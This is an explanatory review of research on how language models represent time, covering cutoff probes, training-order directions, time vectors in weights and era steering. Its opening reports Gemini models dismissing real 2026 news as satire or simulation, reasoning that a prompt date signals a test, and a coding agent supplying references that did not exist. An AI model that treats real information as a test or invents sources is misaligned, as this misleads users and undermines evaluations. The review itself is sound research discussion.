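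A model can find current information through search and still treat it as fictional or simulated. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, gives examples from the written reasoning of Gemini 3 Pro. Asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning described the news reports it found as "alternate reality or satire". In another case, it concluded that its search results were probably simulated and took the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. The final answers were nearly always reasonable. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes similar reasoning about a nonfiction newsletter, which the model treated as a "purely fictional scenario" set in 2025.

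Users have reported milder cases on Google's developer forum. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model attributed timestamps from 2025 to a faulty system clock. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a coding agent supplied references that didn't exist, then explained why it thought 2026 hadn't arrived.

These anecdotes are about one family of models and don't show how common the problem is. In text written up to 2024, most passages set in 2026 are forecasts, plans or fiction, so a model trained on that text has good reason to classify a report from 2026 as one of these.

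The model's mistake is to ignore the delay between its training cutoff and its use. Claude Haiku 5.5 came out four months after its reported cutoff and GPT-5.6 Sol about five months after, and people keep using models long after release. Without other information, a model should therefore assume that the present is later than anything it learned about in training. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* proposes teaching models to expect this, so that they treat surprising search results as ordinary news.

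### Would a probe detect the future?

If a model internally represents where its knowledge ends, a probe might find that representation even when the model's own reports are wrong. Price and colleagues (2024) reported that probes on a model's activations can separate events before its training cutoff from later ones. But these probes may be detecting unfamiliar content rather than the future, because the model has read about almost none of the events after its cutoff.

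*Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in six stages, each on a different set of names. A linear probe could then distinguish names learned in the first stage from names learned in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for names not used to fit the probe. If activations reflect when the model learned a name, they could plausibly also differ for names it never learned.

Two kinds of event would help to separate the explanations. An invented event dated 2015 is unfamiliar but in the past. The 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles are in the future for current models but familiar, since people have written about them for years. A probe that detects the future should place the invented event before the cutoff and the Olympics after it, while a probe that detects unfamiliar content should do the reverse.

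The wording of a text can also reveal its date, through a year, a new product or the name of a recently elected president. GPT-5's denials have this weakness as evidence of self-knowledge, because every question stated the date, which the model could have compared with the cutoff it had learned to report. To control for such clues, researchers could give the same undated headlines to two models with different cutoffs. The probe should then classify headlines from between the two cutoffs as past in the model with the later cutoff and future in the other. That result would show that the probe depends on what each model has learned, but the invented and scheduled events would still be needed to determine whether it detects time or only familiarity.

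## Traces of the order in which facts were learned

Developers usually shuffle the training text, so documents about the 2020 pandemic may come before documents about the 1969 Moon landing. An encoding of when the model learned something would therefore differ from the date direction that probes find in people's names.

The main evidence for such an encoding comes from *Fresh in memory*, a 2025 paper by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Richard Turner and David Krueger, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

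### Six sets of renamed people

The researchers needed a model whose training order they knew, so they fine-tuned one themselves. They took 16,000 famous people from a historical database and replaced each name with a random string such as "sjdhf", so that the model could not recognise anyone from pre-training. For each person, they used four questions and answers about details such as nationality, occupation and dates of birth and death. They then divided the people into six sets of about 2,600 and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on one set after another, going through each set five times.

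The sets differ only in when the model saw them. Someone born in the first century BC could be in the last set, so an encoding of birth dates would not reveal when the model saw that person's set.

After the last stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked a question that the fine-tuning had not included, such as what "sjdhf" means. They averaged the activations at the question's last token over all the aliases in a set, which gave six average activations, c₁ to c₆. The training-order direction is the difference

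c₁ − c₆

averaged over several runs and questions. In four separate runs, each with new aliases, the six averages fell along this direction in exactly the order of training.

Sets 1 and 6 define the direction, so they are expected to be far apart along it. The evidence is the order of the four sets between them, which would be correct by chance only once in 24 times. More impressively, using only the difference between sets 5 and 6 as the direction also put the four earlier sets in order. Using the difference between sets 1 and 2 misplaced a few neighbouring sets.

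The pattern is faint. The plane in which the six averages vary most accounts for only about 1% of the variation among individual activations. By contrast, Gurnee and Tegmark thought the order of dates was one of the larger patterns in the activations for names.

The directions from the four runs were also roughly parallel. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the direction already existed in the pre-trained model, because they would have expected fine-tuning to create a different one each time. That inference is weak, because all four runs started from the same weights and used the same kind of training, which could have produced the same direction each time.

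The averages could line up even if the activations for single aliases overlapped too much to tell apart. The researchers therefore trained linear probes to distinguish the aliases of two sets and tested them on held-out aliases. The probes distinguished set 1 from set 6 with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Neighbouring sets were harder to distinguish, especially the early ones. When the model learned all six sets mixed together from the start, accuracy was 50%, so the sets cannot be distinguished by the aliases alone.

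The result held in other settings. With more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse", and thousands of different sentence patterns, accuracy was about 80%. It stayed the same when training used five times as many examples, once each, so the effect doesn't depend on repeating identical text. Accuracy was about 85% in Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, also showed the effect.

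A model can also learn to report the stage in words. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on two sets in turn, then trained it to answer which stage an alias came from. It answered correctly for 79.8% of the aliases left out of this extra training. The model can use the information when trained to, but the researchers acknowledge that it is unknown whether it does so otherwise. Finding out would require edits along the direction, like those that changed Karl Popper's birth year.

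### Why "recency" is not quite right

The obvious interpretation is that the direction encodes how recently the model learned about a name. To test this, the researchers added a seventh training stage that repeated one of the old sets. That set moved to the recent end, so the direction does not encode when the model first saw a name. Sets the model had never seen lay at the opposite end.

Recency explains two other experiments less well. When one stage lasted 15 epochs (passes through the data) instead of five, its average moved further towards the recent end, although the set was no more recent. The researchers then trained the model for 30 epochs on all six sets mixed together, which made every set equally recent. The averages moved closer together but kept their original order. Accuracy at telling set 1 from set 6 fell from over 90% to about 63% with random aliases, and from about 80%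 to 60% with natural ones.

The 63% figure is slightly inflated because it is the best result among several layers and tokens. But the test set had about 1,000 aliases, so a probe guessing at random would rarely score above 55%, which means some trace of the original order did survive.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the direction might encode the average time of all exposures to a name, but they doubt this explanation too. A plain average would indeed leave a small gap between the sets after mixed training, but it doesn't fit the retraining experiment. If set 4 has five epochs in stage 4 and five more in stage 7, its average is stage 5.5, which is earlier than set 6, but in the experiment it came after set 6. Giving recent exposures more weight would fix this, but then the gap should keep shrinking during mixed training. Instead, accuracy stayed nearly level after the first few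 epochs.

The direction may instead reflect how strongly the model has memorized a name. That would explain why unseen names lie at one end and why both retraining and longer training move a set towards the other. Recent names would score high because later training has not yet overwritten them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that a set trained for 30 epochs would score higher than a later one trained for three, but they did not test this. Memory strength doesn't explain why the sets still differ after 30 epochs of equal treatment. Part of the signal may be left over from the original training, since nothing in mixed training rewards the model for removing it.

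The signal also seems to be tied to names more than to individual facts. In another experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, with different questions in each. Probes identified the stage in which the model had seen a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed even that signal.

### Loss, activation size and confidence

A model usually predicts recent training text better than older text, so a probe for training order might be detecting the model's confidence instead. *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, a blog post responding to the work on training order, fits linear probes to Llama 3.2 1B to predict how high the model had scored the current token just before reading it. R² was above 0.6 in the second half of the layers, except the last layer. An activation therefore contains information about how well the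 model's last prediction turned out. If the model predicts the tokens of a recently learned alias better, a probe for training order could use that information.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in a model fine-tuned on two sets. *Language models’ activations linearly encode training-order recency*, an earlier workshop version of the work, reports that a probe is also right about 90% of the time in this simpler setting. The length of the activations cannot explain this accuracy. At the last token, activations for the second set were 4.5% longer on average, or 0.64 standard deviations. If the lengths are normally distributed with equal variance, a rule based on length alone would be right at most about 62% of the time. At another token, where the average lengths were the same for both sets, the probe was still right about 70% of the time.

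The researchers then controlled for six properties of the activations at once, including length, largest value and spread. They sorted the activations into bins by these properties and discarded examples until every bin had equal numbers from the two sets, so that the properties would no longer help a probe tell the sets apart. Because this left less data, they compared a probe trained on the balanced examples with one trained on a random sample of the same size. The two probes did about equally well at most of the last ten tokens, with a clear difference at only two.

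They repeated the procedure with other groups of statistics:

| Statistics balanced | Effect on the probe |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the next token (seven measures) | Clear loss of accuracy at the same two tokens |
| How well the model predicted the preceding tokens | Almost none at most tokens |
| Uncertainty and variety in 20 sampled continuations | A loss of several percentage points at most tokens |

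The second row is the most directly relevant to the blog post's explanation, and it is evidence against it. The third row suggests that confidence contributes to the signal, but none of the groups removed most of it.

These controls have two gaps. The researchers balanced the probes' training data but not the test data, so a direction that happens to correlate with confidence could still raise a probe's test accuracy, even if training didn't favor that direction. They also balanced each group of statistics separately, so the probes could still be combining several weak cues. The tests make a single simple shortcut unlikely, but they don't establish that the model contains a record of time.

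### Does pre-training leave the same trace?

All of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on artificial facts in separate blocks. Pre-training mixes topics, and a famous name may appear thousands of times throughout it, so it is unclear what "the time the model learned about Dante" would mean. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose using the direction they found to recover the order of pre-training data, but leave this to future work.

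There is a trace of pre-training order in models' predictions. It was found by Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, who wanted to show when one model derives from another. They used the Pythia and OLMo models, whose training order is public. For each sampled passage x, they compared the probability p(x) that the model gives it with the probability p₀(x) from an independently trained reference model, and correlated

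log(p(x) / p₀(x))

with the passage's position in training. Dividing by p₀ allows for the fact that some passages are easier to predict than others. Because the developers had shuffled the data, a reliable correlation can only come from the training order.

Later passages got slightly higher probabilities. The rank correlations between a passage's position in training and its probability were mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, so the effect is tiny for any one passage. A correlation of 0.01 accounts for 0.01% of the variation in ranks, but with a million passages it is ten standard errors above zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues detected the trace in nearly all of the 41 fine-tuned models they tested. In one OLMo model, they could still detect the order of the first pass through the data after the model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens.

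This resembles the order that survived 30 epochs of mixed training but does not confirm that pre-training creates the same direction. The evidence is the model's loss on the passages, and differences in loss are one of the alternative explanations that Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried to rule out. Loss may also be a poor guide to training order. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026) found that a finished model retains some parts of its training data better than others, and that the settings of the training algorithm predict which parts it retains best.

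The training orders of Pythia and OLMo are public, so researchers could test this more closely. They could fit a probe to predict where passages appeared in the training order, then test it on other passages while controlling for loss. Because the correlations are so small, its accuracy would probably be far below 90%.

### When training follows the calendar

Training order matches calendar order if a developer presents text in the order people wrote it. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained a 6-billion-weight model this way on web crawls from 2018 to 2025 in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*. They saved a version after each year and tested it on 7,167 questions about facts that change, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets in a given year. Most of the wrong options were correct answers for neighbouring years.

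Each version of the model trained on crawls in chronological order did best on the year before its last crawl and had lost some accuracy on older facts. A model trained on shuffled crawls did best on 2015 and 2020, and its accuracy on 2024 was close to guessing. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the shuffled model's data ended in 2024, while the final ordered model was also trained on a year of later text about 2024. But the ordered model's best year moved forward with each version, which is good evidence that training order affects which years a model is most accurate on.

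A probe on such a model could easily pick up how recently the model learned a fact instead of the fact's date. Training the model again on the 2019 crawl would help separate the two. Facts from 2019 should then move towards the recent end of a direction that tracks training order, but stay in place on one that tracks dates. Fabre and colleagues tested only the model's answers, not its activations.

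*Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that did examine the models' internals. The models were trained from scratch on invented biographies of 25,000 people, with 1,000 dated records per person from 2000 to 2024. Each person's employer changed about ten times over that period. One model was trained on each person's records in date order, and another on the same records shuffled.

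The year helps the model predict a person's employer much more when the records are shuffled than when they are in date order. If someone spent half the period at one company and half at the other, shuffled records mix the two employers, and only the year indicates which one is correct. The year then provides one bit of information, as much as the result of a coin toss. In date order, the employer is nearly always the same as in the person's previous record, so the model can ignore the year and still predict well. Zhao and Zhu calculated that the year provided 0.69 bits per record in the shuffled data and at most 0.01 bits in the ordered data.

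The shuffled model answered questions about all periods well, while the ordered model did well mainly on the period it had just seen. Zhao and Zhu used activation patching on 115 questions whose answers differed between an earlier year and 2024. The year strongly affected the shuffled model's answer from the first layer's attention heads onwards, but in the ordered model its effect built up slowly and remained weak.

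So a model can favour recent facts because they came last in training, while making little use of the dates written next to them. These models had at most 682 million weights and were trained only on biographies, and Zhao and Zhu did not look for a training-order direction in their activations. The models trained in date order later needed 27% to 58% fewer steps to learn a new or corrected fact, mainly because each new fact initially produced a larger signal for adjusting the weights.

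## Directions in the weights for a training period

Fine-tuning a model on text from a single year changes its weights in a way that depends on the year. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, treat each change as a direction, which they call a time vector. This let them compare the vectors for different periods, average them and add them to a model's weights.

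### Making and combining time vectors

To make a time vector, one takes a pre-trained model with weights θ_pre, fine-tunes a copy on text from a single year or month t, and subtracts the old weights from the new ones:

τ_t = θ_t − θ_pre

Suppose a model had only two weights, 10 and 20. If fine-tuning it on news from 2012 changes them to (14, 21), and fine-tuning the original model on news from 2016 changes them to (12, 25), the time vectors are the differences, (4, 1) and (2, 5). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, is 0.59.

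To reach a year in between, Nylund and colleagues interpolate:

α τ_j + (1 − α) τ_k

With α at 0.5, this gives (3, 3), and adding the original weights produces a model with weights (13, 23). With α at 0.75, the model is closer to 2012, at (13.5, 22). The original weights cancel out, so interpolation is the same as averaging the two fine-tuned models.

The third formula is for updating a model that performs a task, such as summarising articles. Suppose there are human-written summaries from 2012 but only plain articles from 2016. The difference between the plain-text vectors for the two years (marked LM) then stands in for the missing summaries:

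τ_k ≈ α₁ τ_j + (α₂ τ_k^LM − α₃ τ_j^LM)

If the summary vector for 2012 is (6, 2), α₁ is 1 and the other two multipliers are 0.5, the estimate for 2016 is (6, 2) + (1, 2.5) − (2, 0.5) = (5, 4). The method can produce an estimate for a year later than any of the summaries, but it needs text from that year, in this case 2016.

Nylund and colleagues fine-tuned more than 500 copies of T5, a Google model that generates output text from input text. They used versions with 70 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights, and trained them on news from 2012 to 2016 (about 47 million tokens a year), tweets from 2015 to 2020, and labelled examples for several tasks.

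### How fast a model goes out of date

Each model did best on text from its own year and worse the further away the test year was. The table shows the average drop in performance per year of distance, as a percentage of the average performance on the test year.

| Task | T5-small | T5-large | T5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting news text | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Predicting tweets | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
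| Summarising news | 7.0 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Naming the source of a news article | 6.4 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Judging political affiliation | 10.5 | 9.6 | 7.7 |

A straight line accounts for 74% to 95% of the variation in these results. The losses mostly shrink as model size increases, but the fine-tuning method also differed. Nylund and colleagues adjusted all the weights of T5-small but used the more limited LoRA method for the larger models. A model that changes less during fine-tuning may specialise less in its year, which could also explain the smaller losses.

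They also trained 58 copies of T5-small, each on a single month of news, and tested each copy on every month. On its own month, a model's perplexity was 4.4% below the average for that month. It was 0.8% above average on a different month of a different year, but almost exactly average on the same month of a different year. A model trained on one December therefore has a small advantage on other Decembers, presumably because holidays, elections and sports seasons return every year.

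The vectors show the same patterns. Vectors for neighbouring years and months are more similar, and the monthly similarities also have a faint 12-month cycle. Across pairs of years, the strength of the correlation between similarity and performance was 0.74 to 0.87 for news text and 0.63 to 0.67 for summaries and political affiliation.

These correlations are probably too high, because they seem to include each model's comparison with itself, where similarity is exactly 1 and performance is usually best. Nylund and colleagues say they included these self-comparisons for the months. They seem to have done the same for the yearly summaries. Five years give 25 pairs with self-comparisons and 20 without, and a correlation of 0.63 reaches the significance they report only with 25 pairs.

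### Filling in the years between

The interpolation test uses only the models for the first and last years and measures average performance on the years between. These are the results for T5-3B. Lower perplexity is better. ROUGE measures overlap with a reference summary, and F1 here combines the share of each group's members that the model finds with the share of its assignments to that group that are correct.

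| Model | News text (perplexity) | Summaries (ROUGE) | Political affiliation (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 13.92 | 38.56 | 0.689 |
| Last year | 13.84 | 35.09 | 0.697 |
| Equal mixture | 13.77 | 38.86 | 0.777 |
| Best mixture for each year | 13.75 | 40.11 | 0.794 |
| Trained on the test year | 13.65 | 42.36 | 0.834 |

For political affiliation, the equal mixture closes 58% of the gap between the better of the two end models and the models trained on the right year. It closes 37% of the gap for news text and only 8% for summaries. The best mixtures look better, but Nylund and colleagues chose them separately for each year after seeing the results. Some of that gain may come from giving more weight to whichever end model is closer.

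Averaging two fine-tuned models often helps even when time plays no part, because their separate errors partly cancel. The average of the 2012 and 2016 models could therefore do better on 2014 text without being a model of 2014. Better evidence is that the best mixture for 2013 contains more of the 2012 model and the best for 2015 contains more of the 2016 model. The same pattern holds for the months between January and December. But this would also happen if the language of 2013 were just a blend of the language of 2012 and 2016.

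### Reaching past the last year

Nylund and colleagues used the analogy to update a summariser from 2012 to each year up to 2016, and a classifier of political affiliation from 2015 to each year up to 2020. The gains over the old model were generally greater for later target years, and larger models gained more. On political affiliation, T5-small did not improve, while T5-large did worse than the old model on 2016 and 2017 but better on 2019 and 2020.

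They tried 324 combinations of the three multipliers and reported the best one for each target year. Choosing the best one requires labelled examples from that year, which the method assumes are unavailable. Multiplying the old task vector by a constant also improved many of the results, even though this uses no information about the target year. The full analogy usually did better, especially over longer gaps, so the plain-text vectors probably contribute something.

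Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, removed all access to the future. They extended the path of a model's weights in a straight line:

estimated weights = latest weights + α × (latest weights − previous weights)

If the weights were (12, 22) last month and are (13, 24) now, setting α to 1 predicts (14, 26) for next month. Madaan and colleagues chose α from past data alone and tested the method on T5 models with news, and on smaller networks with headlines, paper titles, yearbook photographs and satellite images. Neither this method nor averaging past models consistently beat the latest model. When they used future data to find the best α for summaries, it was often below 1 and sometimes negative. A negative α means that a step back towards the earlier weights would have helped more than a step forwards.

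This shows that the direction from one month to the next is a poor guide to the month after. It does not refute the analogy, which uses text from the target year.

### Why one model for all years is harder

Nylund and colleagues also averaged the vectors for every year to get a single model for the whole period.

| T5-small | News text (perplexity) | Summaries (ROUGE) | Political affiliation (F1) |
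|---|---|---|---|
| Best single year | 34.45 | 38.95 | 0.710 |
| Average of all years | 34.70 | 33.05 | 0.608 |
| Selective average | 34.45 | 38.95 | 0.720 |
| Trained on all years together | 29.17 | 40.07 | 0.785 |

The selective average adds a year only if doing so improves the result. For news text and summaries, it scored the same as the best single year, so adding other years evidently did not help.

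One reason is that an average of five vectors keeps only a fifth of what is specific to each year, while an average of two keeps half. Another likely reason is that facts differ between years. A model for all the years has to work out from the rest of a text whether "the prime minister" is David Cameron or Theresa May. A model trained on a single year rarely has to do this, so averaging several such models can't produce the skill. Zhao and Zhu's models trained in date order made little use of the year for a similar reason. Some of the gap also comes from the amount of training, since the model trained on all years saw several times as much text as any of the others.

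*How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?* (Udandarao, Roth and colleagues, 2024) reports the same weakness in models that match images with text. The experiments used a sequence of 20 tasks, so "time" here means the order of the tasks, not calendar periods. Merging models that had all started from the original weights worked less well than continuing to train one model while revisiting old data. Elaborate merging formulas were hardly better than a simple average. Whether each new model started from the earlier ones mattered more than the formula. Larger models benefited more from merging.

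### Dates, or the things that change with them?

Each year of news has its own topics, names and vocabulary, and none of these experiments holds them fixed while changing the date. Nylund and colleagues came closest when they took a T5-small model trained on the first year of data and replaced parts of it with the same parts of a model trained on the final year. On political affiliation, replacing everything raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.80. Replacing only the embeddings, the table of input vectors for tokens, had no effect, while replacing everything else gave the full gain. On news text, replacing everything except the embeddings gave only about half of the gain.

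The vectors therefore contain more than new meanings for single tokens. They could still reflect topics and names, because a model combines the tokens of a name in its later layers. The test is also imperfect, since parts of a model adapt to each other during training. On tweets, every partial replacement at least roughly doubled the perplexity, although the complete replacement lowered it.

Larger-scale evidence comes from *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on 114 monthly web crawls in order, from May 2013 to July 2024, and compared them with a model trained on all the crawls. A 3-billion-weight model had about 19% higher perplexity than the comparison model on documentation for PyTorch, a fast-changing programming library, written after the model's latest crawl. On mathematics questions from after that crawl, the difference was about 1%. The tests cover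 different spans of years, but a gap this large suggests that a model becomes outdated faster on subjects that change faster.

"Time is encoded in the weights" is true in the weaker sense that the weights show which period a model was trained on, and training on neighbouring periods changes them in similar ways. Training on any text that changes gradually, such as the successive chapters of a long novel, would presumably produce the same pattern. The stronger claim, that some direction in the weights represents the date itself, needs a test without topical clues. The tense test that van Adrichem and colleagues used would be suitable, because its prompt, "In [year] there", names no topic. If models fine-tuned on text from 2012 and 2016 switched from "was" to "will" at different years, and the average of the two models switched at a year in between, the vectors would contain something close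 to a present year.

### Is there a smooth path through the weights?

*Towards understanding evolution of science through language model series* (Dong, Lyu and Ke, 2024) objects that T5 was already trained on text from many dates, which makes the meaning of a time vector unclear. The objection is partly right, because a year that the original model knows well may need a smaller change. But every time vector is calculated by subtracting the same original weights, so mixed dates in those weights can't by themselves put the vectors in chronological order.

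Dong and colleagues trained a model with 110 million weights from scratch on scientific papers up to 2008, then continued training it on one year of papers at a time up to 2020. The weights of the 13 resulting models lie along a smooth, roughly parabolic curve when plotted on their first two principal components. These components account for over 60% of the variation in most layers and nearly 90% in the embeddings.

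The curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because each model's training starts from the previous model's final weights. If every year's training moved the weights the same distance in an unrelated random direction, the first two components of 13 models would still account for about 77% of the variation, and the points would lie close to a parabola. Only the embeddings clearly exceed 77%, which could result from a steady drift or a few unusually large steps.

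Madaan and colleagues confirmed how much the starting point matters. The weights of T5-small followed a smooth path when they trained it on one month after another, but a noisy, disjointed one when they trained a separate copy on each month, starting from the original model each time. Nylund and colleagues did find an ordered chain of months among separately trained models, but their mapping method pulls near neighbours together, so it can produce a clear chain from weak similarities.

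Dong and colleagues also averaged pairs of earlier and later models, from 2013 with 2015 to 2008 with 2020, and compared each average with the real 2014 model. All the averages did about as well as the real model at classifying papers by field and spotting interdisciplinary ones. However, Dong and colleagues trained a new classifier on each model's activations, and these classifiers could compensate for many differences between the models.

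### Families of models trained by period

Some researchers train a separate model for each period, mainly so that it can't use later knowledge when it forecasts or simulates the past. *Time Machine GPT*, by Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024), presents a series of such models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes the series as twelve models the size of GPT-2 small, with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. It also describes a newer family, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

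Families of models trained on text from different periods differ in whether their weights can be compared. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes yearly models from 1999 to 2024, each trained further from the previous year's model, so subtracting one year's weights from the next year's gives the change made by one year of text. In *SciTBERT* (2026), every model starts from scratch and has its own tokeniser, so the same row of the embedding matrix can belong to different tokens in different models.

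Models trained from separate random starts are also hard to average. For example, a network might multiply its input by 3 in one neuron and by −1 in another, set negative results to zero and add the two. A second network with the neurons swapped computes the same thing, but averaging the two networks' weights gives 1 and 1. For an input of −1, the first two networks output 1 and the averaged network outputs 0.

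Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, therefore combined predictions instead of weights. They trained six models of 480 million weights each from scratch on two-year slices of web text from 2013 to 2024. For a question about 2018, their system leaves out the models for later periods and mixes the probabilities from the rest. This cut errors based on future knowledge by up to 15%. On general tasks, however, the best mixture of all six models averaged 49.6%, compared with 52.5% for one model trained on all the text. The single model learned from 100 billion tokens and the separate ones from only 9 to 25 billion each, so the lower score may come from dividing the data at all rather than from dividing it by date.

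### Do newer and larger models behave the same way?

Making a model larger does not eliminate its loss of performance over time. In *TiC-LM*, models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights were trained on the same number of tokens without revisiting old crawls. On later months, both sizes had a perplexity about 17% higher than that of a same-sized model trained on everything. On older months, the gap was 8% for the smaller models and 7% for the larger ones. Mixing in old crawls removed most of the forgetting of older months but did not help with later ones.

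*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares each model's prediction loss on text from before and after its cutoff. The loss was 42% higher after the cutoff for Llama 3.1 8B, 41% higher for a 13-billion-weight model with a 1930 cutoff, and 30% higher for a 7-billion-weight model with a 1913 cutoff. The texts are divided differently for each model, so the percentages don't rank the models, but they show that large models are also worse at predicting text from after their cutoff.

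Further training on recent text has effects less specific to that period than the T5 results suggest. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models on web pages collected after the models' cutoffs. Scores on questions about later news rose in five of the six, but so did scores on earlier news, perhaps because most of the pages were new copies of pages at old addresses. On true/false questions, OLMo 2 7B gained 12 percentage points for later events and 17 for earlier ones, which means that much of the improvement can't be new knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, the gain was more specific to the later period, at 6 points for later events and 2 for earlier ones.

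Öncel and colleagues did not compare the directions in which the weights moved. The evidence for ordered time vectors still comes mainly from T5, which is far smaller and older than current models. Öncel and colleagues did find that LoRA works as well as full training when it adds enough weights, so repeating the time-vector experiments on newer models should take fewer computing resources.

### From weights to activations

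No published experiment appears to have compared time vectors with the date directions that probes find in activations. There is a general way to do it. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026), which is not about dates, gives an approximation for how a small change δ in the weights θ shifts the activation h for a text x:

h(x; θ + δ) − h(x; θ) ≈ D h(x; θ) δ

Here D h measures how strongly the activation responds to each weight. The shift in the activation depends on the text. In a model with one activation, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, moving from the 2012 weights to the 2016 weights in the earlier example changes (w₁, w₂) by (−2, 4). This lowers the activation by 2 for the input (1, 0) and raises it by 4 for the input (0, 1). A direction in the weights therefore doesn't correspond to a single direction in the activations, but its average effect over many texts is a direction that researchers could compare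 with the one a probe finds.

The match will probably be poor, because fine-tuning a model on news from 2016 should not push every name towards a later date. The model should still place Dante in the Middle Ages, for example. The average shift may have more in common with era vectors, such as those in *Time Travel Engine* (2026), which researchers add to activations to move a model's output towards an earlier period.

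## Moving a model into an earlier era

A letter-writer in 1850 differed from one today in language, knowledge and outlook. He wrote "to-day", had never heard of a telephone and might have blamed cholera on bad air. If a language model represents these features of an era together, changing one should change the others; otherwise, it could write Shakespearean English about smartphones. Researchers have tried to move models into the past by adding era vectors to their activations, by fine-tuning and by prompting.

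### The Time Travel Engine

*Time Travel Engine*, by An, Liu and colleagues, divides English and Chinese into four eras each:

| Era | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 450–1150 | 12th century BC to 3rd century AD |
| Middle | 1150–1500 | 4th to 12th century |
| Early Modern | 1500–1700 | 13th to early 20th century |
| Modern | From 1700 | From the early 20th century |

The researchers told a model to speak from one of these eras and gave it 15 tasks, such as explaining an eclipse or treating a fever. They then repeated the tasks with a modern instruction. In each layer, the era vector is the difference

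average activation under the old instruction − average activation under the modern instruction

Because the tasks are the same, their topics should mostly cancel out. A second version mixes this vector with one computed from real texts of the period. A third fits a smooth curve through the positions of the four eras, so researchers can also pick a point between two eras. A fourth fits the curve to the mixed vectors.

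While the model writes, they add the era vector v to the activation h:

h + λ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

They set λ between 0.05 and 0.15, so the added vector is 5% to 15% as long as the activation. When asked how to live a good life, Qwen2.5 14B then wrote about "vertue" in Early Modern English. With the Old Chinese vector, it recommended filial piety and reverence and cited the *Book of Rites*. In these examples, the outlook changed along with the language. The model also predicted unseen historical texts better with the vector for their own era than with the vectors for other eras.

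An and colleagues conclude that the model represents history as a continuous curve. Their evidence is weak, because all the samples come from four eras and a smooth curve can pass through any four points. A better test would steer the model to a point between two eras and check whether it became better at predicting texts from the years around their boundary.

### What leaks through from the future

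To test the model's knowledge, the researchers asked questions such as "Who are famous philosophers?" and dated everything named in the answers. Future leakage is the share of named things that date from after the target era, such as Kant in an answer from the Old era. Precision is the share from the target era or earlier. The table gives average leakage over the three older eras, with precision in brackets.

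| Model | Simple vector | Mixed with real texts | Curve | Curve with real texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 0.338 (0.362) | 0.428 (0.505) | 0.324 (0.543) | 0.260 (0.607) |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.370 (0.613) | 0.299 (0.684) | 0.364 (0.535) | 0.356 (0.644) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.187 (0.597) | 0.307 (0.559) | 0.316 (0.567) | 0.420 (0.530) |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 0.260 (0.740) | 0.331 (0.652) | 0.329 (0.621) | 0.449 (0.518) |

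In the Qwen base model, the curve with real texts had less average leakage than the simple vector (0.260 compared with 0.338), but the standard deviations, 0.319 and 0.357, were as large as the averages. With that much spread, each method would need about 150 answers for the difference to reach two standard errors. Llama and Gemma did better with the simple vector.

It is also unclear why the curve should help. Four points span at most three dimensions, so a curve that passed exactly through all of them would give the same vectors as the simple method at the eras tested. Any real improvement must come from smoothing or dropping a dimension, not from the path between the eras.

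Leakage and precision should add up to 1 by definition, but for the simple vector in the Qwen base model they add up to only 0.70. Perhaps some answers named nothing that could be dated and were scored as zero on both measures. If so, leakage in the remaining answers was 48% with the simple vector and 30% with the curve and real texts, which would make the curve look better in this model. Precision is also lenient, since a model that named only Aristotle would score perfectly for every era.

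These comparisons are all between steering methods, so they don't show whether an era vector works better than the instruction it came from. *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* compares steering with stating the year in the question, using questions about the heads of government of 175 countries. For 2010, Llama 2 70B scored 20.0 when the question gave no year, 55.6 when it did, and 63.0 when the researchers instead added the activations for "2010" in one layer. They report the best layer for each year, which favours steering, and they tested only one kind of fact.

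### Separating the date from the style

An and colleagues also tried to remove style from the era vectors. They collected sentences with the same meaning from different eras, such as "Time waits for no one" and "Tyme abideth noon, it passeth as a streem". They found the main directions in which the activations for these sentences differed and subtracted the era vector's component along them. If the remaining vector still kept later inventions and people out of the answers, it would contain more than old spelling and grammar.

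In the Qwen base model with the curve and real texts, removing style slightly reduced average leakage, from 0.193 to 0.169, but clearly increased leakage for the Old era. Across all four models and four methods, average leakage rose in 11 of 16 cases, including every case for Llama and Gemma.

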